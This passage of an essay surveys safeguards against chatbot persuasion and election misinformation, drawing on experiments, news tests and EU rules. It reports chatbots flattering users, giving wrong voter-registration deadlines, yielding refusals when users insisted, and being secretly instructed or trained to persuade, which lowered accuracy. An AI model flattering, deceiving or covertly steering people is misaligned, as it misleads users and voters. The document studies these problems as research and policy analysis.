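A permanent warning on a mostly accurate chatbot therefore does more harm than good, even though Orchinik and Rand found that theirs didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI generally. Disclosure makes more sense when somebody has instructed the chatbot to persuade. A campaign's chatbot presents facts that suit the campaign, and people who know this can allow for it, just as someone who knows a chatbot is pro-tariff can allow for its slant. Because the disclosure appears only in such cases, people are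 also less likely to get used to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a campaign could write a misleading disclosure, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

These warnings can help people who can't tell good arguments from bad, because people can be wary of an argument without finding its flaw. The warnings are less useful to people who want to believe the conclusion. The experiments mostly had the AI argue against people's existing opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone would resist an AI designed to agree with them.

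### Doubts and sources

A chatbot can also express doubt about particular answers, but this helps people only if those answers are more likely to be wrong. Hedging every answer only adds another general warning. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the confidence expressed in the wording matched the model's internal probability that the answer was correct.

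When a chatbot expresses doubt, people may also be more likely to check its answers. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six participants, people answered obscure quiz questions with the help of a chatbot that gave a source for each answer. They opened the source 30% of the time when the chatbot sounded sure and 70% of the time when its answer began with "I'm not sure".

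The pilot's results also give reason to worry about its small sample. Half of the sources were irrelevant to the answer. When people opened a source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the source was relevant and 16% if it wasn't. The remaining figures imply that, when people left the source closed, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about six in ten with a relevant one. They couldn't have known which sources were relevant, so that gap must be due to chance in a tiny sample or to which questions came up. The rise in checking is large enough to justify a proper trial, but not to support a firm conclusion.

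Citations also reassure people who never open them. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's trust even when attached at random. Sohn and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations didn't support the answer. Physicians did resist most wrong answers that they judged a source didn't support, but they had to look at the source to judge that.

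Citations help people who can't judge an answer but can read a source, provided they care enough to click. A company could do more for everyone else by having its system compare each source with the answer and remove the ones that don't match. Even a source that matches the answer may be poor. According to NPR's reporting before the 2026 midterms, campaigns and political influence operations now publish material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

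### A track record that somebody else keeps

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, quick feedback on whether past advice was right reduced students' reliance on a bad adviser more than anything else did. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Feedback is the best-supported safeguard for people who can't tell good advice from bad, but it won't do much for people who don't mind being wrong about a subject such as tariffs.

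Nobody tells users whether a chatbot's answers were right. A company can't tell a user that its chatbot was wrong about steel unless it knows the right answer, and if it knew, it should have given that answer in the first place. But companies and outside testers can ask a chatbot many questions with known answers and publish how often it is wrong on each subject. A user could then know, for example, that the chatbot is right 90% of the time about medicines and 50% of the time about tariffs, without having to learn this from his own mistakes.

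The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and in 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. These figures come from *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story published the day before the November midterm elections.

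Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave voters in one Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them would have discovered the error only after the real deadline had passed. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar.

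Published error rates for chatbots are easy to misread. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, reports a 5.1% error rate across all the voter questions in an October test. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a different study, by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Both figures may be right, but someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a registration deadline needs the error rate for deadline questions.

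### Getting the answer right in the first place

A company can also hold its chatbot to a standard of accuracy on subjects where errors do the most harm. This requires no effort from users, so voters get the right deadline even if they hardly care or never click on a source.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that when an American asks ChatGPT how to register or where to vote, it can draw on data that the group Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials and updates through the election period. Answers also link to official sites, and live vote counts come from the Associated Press.

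ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude or Copilot in the October test, but the test doesn't show whether the official data was the reason. OpenAI announced on 20 October that the connection was live, and the published figures don't separate earlier answers from later ones. One wrong answer in ten is still a lot for questions about when to register.

People also like chatbots that work from checked material. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas took part in an experiment on such a chatbot. Those who used it rated its information trustworthy and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote. This is encouraging for companies that worry accurate chatbots will bore their customers. The ratings are weaker evidence that the answers were accurate, since people in other experiments gave good ratings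 to advisers that flattered them.

On some subjects, companies have chosen to have chatbots refuse rather than try to answer accurately. NPR tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York races to three invented voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, such as a claim to be in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative to consider. Gemini kept declining, and none of the five gave the independent a list. Tim Chambers of the Dewey Square Group told NPR that the researchers call these "leaky refusals".

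A refusal that users can overcome by insisting protects only people who didn't much want an answer. The harm in NPR's test may have been small, because the lists followed preferences the voters had already stated, and a conservative who opposes gun laws hardly needs a chatbot to identify the Republican candidate. Anthropic said that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000 US conversations during a week in September.

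### Training a chatbot not to flatter

Accuracy standards can't settle whether a man should apologise to his brother-in-law, but a company can at least stop its chatbot from siding with him automatically. Training on people's ratings is one source of this flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and later said the update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers can reduce flattery by giving ratings less weight, or by training on examples where the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

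This is one of the few safeguards that assume users won't notice the problem. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering AI more, so a safeguard that relied on users to spot flattery would probably fail.

Experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Naveed and Fain provide evidence that less flattery helps users. They reduced flattery by changing chatbots' instructions, so they can't show how reliably training would do the same. Training has had modest success so far, since even recent models still favour whatever the user is leaning towards.

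Extra flattery didn't make Conlon and Schwardmann's participants want a chatbot more, so a company could probably remove some flattery without losing many customers. It would risk losing more by building a chatbot as blunt as Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version. Someone determined to get agreement can still go elsewhere, or complain until the chatbot gives in. Training chatbots to flatter less therefore mainly helps people who would accept an honest answer if they got one.

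### Measuring persuasion before release

A developer can also test how much a new model changes people's opinions, and restrict or delay it if the effect is too large. The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. It examined what makes a model persuasive and what the trade-offs are.

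In one study, researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. For the open models in the study, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Having the models copy earlier successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive.

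Instructions had larger effects on accuracy. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive and less accurate than any other instruction did. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than one from August 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed in its training.

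The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. A chatbot built for maximum persuasion would make 22 claims, of which 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. It would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

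False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models probably make false claims because they run out of good facts when pushed to produce many. If so, a rule requiring accuracy would do little to hinder an honest campaigner. It would hinder a dishonest one more, as the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest.

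The results favour accuracy rules over warnings, although they come from separate studies. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote mostly false theories by about two-thirds, and its power to correct them by about a tenth. A warning can have this selective effect only if readers can tell accurate arguments from inaccurate ones. Release tests should measure accuracy as well as persuasiveness, because otherwise a model that is good at correcting mistakes would look as dangerous as one that is good at spreading them.

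Release tests are a limited safeguard because anyone can download an open model and train it to be more persuasive after its developer has finished testing. Training for persuasion made one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave people a chatbot to use outside the laboratory for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of the people who had used an ordinary chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject, because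 people don't often talk to chatbots about the economy.

Release tests mostly resemble the single conversation, so they measure what a model can do when someone is willing to argue with it. But small effects can still matter. If opinion on a question were evenly split, and one company's chatbot shifted everyone's view the same way by 0.034 standard deviations, the split would become about 51 to 49. The experiment covered one topic, and a company that wanted to shift opinion could raise a topic more often, though users would then be more likely to notice.

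### What companies and the European Union require

The leading companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they list dangerous capabilities and promise precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally included persuasion among four risks to measure before release. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, misuse investigations, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Its 2026 election policy follows that approach, banning political advertisements and mass campaign messages and committing ChatGPT to avoid manipulating users or concealing relevant facts to nudge them.

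Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that somebody could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but made no commitment, saying that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, as OpenAI did.

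The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since February 2025 its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in similarly harmful ways. It might well cover a chatbot that deceived someone into a ruinous investment, but probably not one that moved people's opinions on housing policy by 12 points with carefully chosen facts.

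Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That is a reasonable protection against impersonation, but as a safeguard against persuasion it amounts to the label that had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

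The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring tests before release. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they are complying with the EU AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign have to assess harmful manipulation alongside three other risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control) and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. They propose the limit themselves, which is hard to set sensibly when the results of a laboratory test and of eight weeks of ordinary use differ tenfold.

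### Who decides what is accurate?

Many people object to these safeguards on principle. Adults choose their newspapers and friends without a regulator's help, and Mercier's long list of failed propaganda campaigns suggests that they are hard to fool. In the eight-week experiment, even a chatbot with secret instructions had little effect, which supports the objection. On this view, the rules insult users' judgement to solve a small problem. They also give a lot of power to whoever sets the standard of accuracy, which in practice means a few companies or the governments that pressure them.

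The New Republic reported that in the summer of 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed that a company could be committing consumer fraud if it steers its chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also recommend disclosure. But an official who thinks the evidence on climate change is ideological could use such a policy against a chatbot that reports that evidence correctly.

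Parts of the objection have good replies. Showing people a chatbot's instructions doesn't replace their judgement. The participants who saw them argued more and stayed in the conversation, as one would hope of people thinking for themselves. And a company has to decide what its chatbot tells people about registration deadlines, so it is better to decide carefully and in public. Clark and colleagues argue that companies can choose the right tool for a user's question with very little loss of freedom, for example by sending the user to a better source. A voter who gets a link to the state's election office can still ignore it.

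Outsiders can also check the standard. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, argues that trust in AI should rest on properties that others can verify, such as demonstrated competence and claims that people can test and refute. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* proposes that companies write policies on voting advice and that a politically independent agency audit them, without prescribing a right way to vote. It adds that some countries, including Canada, have no suitable agency. An auditor could be biased, but it would have to publish its reasons. The test reported by NPR shows that a nonprofit can do some of this work without legal powers.

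These replies work best where there is an official or settled answer, such as a state's voter registration deadline or the rule that the importer pays the tariff at the border. Whether the tariff is a good idea has no such answer, and there the objection seems to me only partly right. Nobody should impose an answer, but a company can still require that the claims on each side be true.

Clark and colleagues suggest letting users control how a chatbot treats knowledge, including how readily it should risk a wrong answer rather than give none. A cautious user could then ask for fewer answers and better evidence. But someone who wants to hear that foreigners pay the tariff could use the same controls to get that answer, unless the company prevented users from lowering the standard of accuracy. Clark and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to users' preferences at the expense of everything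 else can lead to sycophancy.
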